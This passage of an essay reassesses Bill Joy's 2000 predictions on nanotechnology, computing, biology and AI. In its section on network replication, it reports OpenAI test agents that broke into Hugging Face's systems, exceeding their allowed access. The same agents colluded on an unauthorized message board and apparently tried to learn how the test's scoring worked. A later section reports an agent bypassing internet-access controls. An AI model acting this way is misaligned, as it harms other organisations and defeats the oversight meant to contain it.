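Mody also describes an earlier rival to silicon, superconducting circuits, on which IBM spent perhaps a quarter of a billion of today's dollars. The circuits switched faster than silicon ones in small demonstrations, but IBM cancelled the work in 1983 because silicon had kept improving and the remaining advantage was too small to justify the change. Rolf Landauer, an IBM physicist who had watched many such proposals come and go, thought they got too much attention because their champions advertise the strengths, while people who see the weaknesses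 have little reason to speak up until late. Joy heard about molecular electronics from its champions. Had he looked at the record of silicon's rivals, he would have found little reason to expect it to replace silicon quickly. By Mody's account, the carbon and molecular alternatives have displaced silicon "not at all commercially".

### Assemblers

Joy predicted "the enabling breakthrough" to assemblers by 2020, not assemblers themselves. That is harder to refute, because people may recognize such a breakthrough only years later. A determined defender could cite DNA origami, a method of folding long strands of DNA into chosen shapes, which researchers have used to position parts to within a nanometre or so. But the strands fold themselves in solution, and nothing picks up a molecule and places it according to a program. No laboratory has built a machine that makes objects the way Drexler described,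 let alone one that copies itself, and none appears close.

Joy had expected profits from molecular circuits to pay for research into all kinds of nanotechnology. Those profits never came, but the field did receive a good deal of public money, most of which went into materials. *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, by the economic policy writer James Pethokoukis, lists what people actually got: waterproof fabrics, scratch-resistant coatings and engine lubricants. Tour had predicted this in 2002, when he said that the likely winners were products in which the tiny component was "merely playing a passive role".

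The failure of the forecast doesn't settle the argument between Drexler and Smalley. One would expect it if assemblers are impossible, but also if they are possible but very difficult and hardly anyone has paid for an attempt.

### A million times faster

Joy did not define "powerful", so the comparison needs a measure. A reasonable one is the greatest number of ordinary 32-bit calculations a machine can perform per second.

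| Machine | Calculations a second | Compared with 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| PC with a 1-gigahertz Pentium III (March 2000) | 4 billion | 1 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090, a $2,000 graphics card for a desktop computer (2025) | About 105 trillion | About 26,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 processors for data centres (2025) | About 5,800 trillion | About 1.4 million |

Joy wrote that people would be able to build such machines "in quantity", and companies already buy the cabinets in quantity. Taken literally, his prediction came true about five years early. But a cabinet costs millions of dollars, and he probably had in mind something nearer the price of a personal computer. On that reading, progress is behind his schedule. Doubling every 18 months for 26 years gives a factor of about 165,000, six times the graphics card's speedup. To reach a factor of a million by 2030, desktop machines would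 have to double in speed every nine months from now on.

The ratio also depends on the type of calculation. Many AI programs can work with much less precise four-bit numbers, and Nvidia advertises about 3,400 trillion of those operations a second for the same card. That would bring the ratio above 800,000, although it compares less precise calculations with more precise ones.

By December 2003, a little over four years after hearing Hasslacher's news, Joy expected much less and had mostly returned to his earlier view. He told Reiss that conventional silicon had at least a decade left, which would bring a 100-fold improvement, or perhaps 1,000-fold if programmers also found faster methods. He expected Moore's law to end "maybe around 2014". He did not mention molecular electronics in the interview.

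That forecast was too gloomy. In 2026 factories were mass-producing chips at least four generations beyond those of 2014, and a new factory cost somewhat over $20 billion, about a tenth of what Reed and Tour's experts had feared for 2015. But Joy would have been right about clock speed. The personal computer he described to Reiss ran at 2 gigahertz, and the fastest desktop chips now run at about three times that. Most of the gain in performance since then has come from doing thousands of calculations in parallel.

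### Where machine intelligence came from

The graphics card in the table performs almost exactly the 100 trillion operations a second that Moravec thought would match human performance, but adding one to a computer does not make the computer intelligent. Holland, Davies and Dertouzos were right to tell Joy that speed alone would not produce intelligence.

They were less accurate about how long the rest would take. At Stanford, Holland had estimated that a machine playing Go by checking positions would need another 150 years of doublings. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. By studying records of human games and playing against itself, it had learned which moves were worth considering, so it could ignore nearly all the positions in Holland's calculation.

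AlphaGo was a learned model. Instead of writing rules for such a program, programmers give it millions or billions of adjustable numbers and a large set of examples, and a training procedure changes the numbers little by little until the program's answers improve. The basic method dates from the 1980s, but computers were then too slow for it to achieve much. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, published by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton in 2012, described a program that recognized objects in photographs far better than its rivals. They trained it for about a week on two graphics cards made for video games. The language models of the 2020s use the same idea, with far more computing hardware and much of the text on the internet.

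Joy was roughly right that more computing power would bring machine intelligence closer, but wrong about where the power would come from. Molecular circuits and Kurzweil's brain scanners played no part. Machine learning also avoided the obstacle Joy knew best, that people are bad at designing complicated software, because nobody has to design the details of a learned model. But nobody fully understands those details either, which Joy, who worried about unreliable systems, would not have wanted.

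Whether engineers can build the "intelligent robot" that Joy thought possible by 2030 depends on how physically capable he meant it to be. Programs can already write software and prove new theorems, but machines with bodies have lagged behind. Joy called it a small step from one such robot to a species that makes evolved copies of itself. That step still looks large, because every robot needs chips from a factory that costs $20 billion.

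### What a few people can do with biology

Joy wrote about small groups in the present tense, as if they already had the means of mass destruction or were about to get them. In the 26 years since, no small group has killed people on that scale with an engineered organism. This is good evidence against his claim that such destruction was "widely within the reach" of small groups in 2000. It is weaker evidence about 2026, because AI programs can now explain laboratory work to anyone who asks.

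AI models explain laboratory work very well on paper. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains practical questions of the kind that come up when an experiment goes wrong. OpenAI's o3 model got 44 percent right, compared with 22 percent for expert virologists answering questions chosen to suit their own specialities.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such knowledge helps a beginner at the bench. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together stood in for the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group, or about four people compared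 with five. The AI group did somewhat better at most individual tasks, including cell culture, where 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet-only group. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, AI could have hindered the novices slightly or helped them considerably.

This trial is the best available evidence on Joy's claim that "knowledge alone" would be enough, and it counts against him. Participants had more information than they could use but lacked practice, and about 19 in 20 failed to finish. However, so few finished that the trial could not have reliably detected even a doubling of the completion rate. It also used models from mid-2025, and nobody has published a comparable trial with the stronger models of 2026. Novices are also not the only concern. The AI company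 Anthropic wrote in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel weapons.

Joy's related claim, that nobody could build a shield against genetic engineering in time, looks worse than it did. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorized a vaccine that December. Eleven months was too slow for the millions who died, but it was much faster than anyone had managed before. The designers started from the published genome, the sort of document that Joy and Kurzweil had wanted to keep out of public view in 2005. (COVID-19 can't count for or against the prediction about small groups, because scientists still disagree about how the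 pandemic began.)

### Replication on a network

Joy wrote that copying on a network "at worst" disables a machine or takes down a network or service. This was out of date by 2010, when security researchers discovered a program called Stuxnet. It had copied itself from computer to computer until it reached the controls of an Iranian uranium plant, where it made centrifuges spin until they broke.

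The remark took on another meaning after an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorized, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test's scoring worked.

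OpenAI had started the agents itself, so this was not self-replication. But Joy feared replication because of the large numbers it could produce, and here a company had supplied large numbers of agents. He had allowed for harm from crashes, but the agents did harm without having to crash anything. They got into another company's computers and used them for a purpose that nobody had given them. Joy had thought of runaway programs as a nuisance because the programs he knew could only repeat themselves, whereas these could divide up a problem and share what they learned.

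The incident is much less serious than the disaster Joy feared, and some people in the field think the alarm about it is excessive. In the interview *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), Kaplan discusses the rogue-agent incidents and sees the real risks elsewhere. Still, a writer who wanted an example of technology with "no brakes" would now probably start with software, which Joy had treated as the harmless case.

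### Restraint in practice

The closest thing to relinquishment since 2000 is a recommendation not to make mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024 Kate Adamala, who had worked towards mirror cells herself, and 37 other scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that immune systems might fail to recognize such a bacterium, and that the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. If it found enough food, it could spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists recommended that nobody make one unless strong evidence appeared that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for the attempt.

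Mirror life is a strong example for Joy's argument. The scientists based their case on self-replication, doubted that anyone could build an adequate defence, and acted at least a decade before mirror life was likely to exist. The Los Angeles Times had objected in 2000 that weapons treaties offered no precedent for holding back from a technology that nobody had yet built, but mirror life now provides one.

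This precedent requires little sacrifice, however. No industry depends on mirror bacteria, few laboratories could try to make them, and the scientists would let work continue on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. Their proposal is the kind of fine-grained relinquishment Kurzweil recommended. So far it is only a recommendation, and nobody knows how well it would work if a government or a company wanted the organism.

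In AI, by contrast, restraint would be expensive. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, wrote that his former employer and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Four days later Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the speed of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself to the first of these without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match it, as ANI reported that month in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*

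Like Joy's, these warnings come from people who helped build the technology. Coxon did roughly what Joy wanted scientists of conscience to do, and evaluators inside a company are a small version of the inspections in the essay. But Joy wanted some knowledge left alone for good, while Amodei asked for a slower pace, and a company that slows down still intends to build the technology. Joy also took comfort that no enemy was forcing anyone to hurry, and he called an arms race over the new technologies "perhaps the greatest risk". Coxon says such a race is now under way between companies.

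Critics suspect the motives of people who give such warnings. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, the Canadian technology critic Paris Marx argues that people in the industry are not the most trustworthy sources on where it is heading, and that talk of the technology's terrible power helps the industry make money. That is a fair reason to check what an executive says, though a warning can be profitable and still be true. The criticism fits Coxon poorly, since NDTV reported that he left the company before his shares vested.

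The actual halts have mostly followed accidents. After one of its agents bypassed controls on its internet access on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause training and most other work with its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). Joy told Reiss in 2003 that only a catastrophe would make scientists accept limits. So far, smaller events have been enough to cause pauses, but nobody has given up the research.

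### A turn to pessimism?

Pethokoukis wrote his reappraisal in the spring of 2024, soon after Vernor Vinge died. He divides people into "Up Wing" and "Down Wing", terms he took from a 1973 futurist manifesto, according to *Accelerating to Where?*, The New Atlantis' review of his book. Up Wingers expect growth and technology to solve big problems, while Down Wingers fear that any change will be for the worse. Pethokoukis dates the end of America's last Up Wing period to 2000 and picks Joy's essay as the symbol of the change. The essay was all the more striking because it appeared in *Wired*, which had promised its readers a 25-year boom in 1997 and where Kevin Kelly had told them in September 1999 that they would soon be millionaires.

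The essay works well enough as a symbol, but it is hard to see it as a cause. The Nasdaq share index peaked on 10 March 2000, three days before the magazine went on sale. Pethokoukis himself lists the attacks of September 11, the Iraq war, the financial crisis and the pandemic among the reasons Americans might miss the late 1990s, and one magazine article is minor by comparison.

Pethokoukis's more specific charge is that the essay may have helped to stop Drexler's kind of nanotechnology. The federal programme that began in 2000 never pursued it, "possibly" because of the dangers Joy described. This may be partly true, since Smalley worried that frightening stories would erode public support for the field. But Smalley also said publicly that assemblers could not work, which is reason enough for officials not to fund them, and there had been very little research on their design even before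 Joy wrote. Pethokoukis also argues that the essay was not prescient, since Joy's nanomachines are still science fiction. But if the essay is part of the reason they do not exist, their absence is poor evidence that Joy was wrong about them.

Pethokoukis quotes the economist Eli Dourado to show what the world may have lost. Dourado reckons that even if nanotechnology had only a 1 percent chance of doubling the world's output, getting it a year sooner would be worth about a trillion dollars. The sum is correct, because the world produces roughly $100 trillion a year. But the same reasoning has to apply to the dangers. A 1 percent chance of losing everything means an expected loss of at least 1 percent of all future output and lives, which is far more than the loss from a year's delay. Joy never did this calculation, but he was more or less asking people to refuse that risk.
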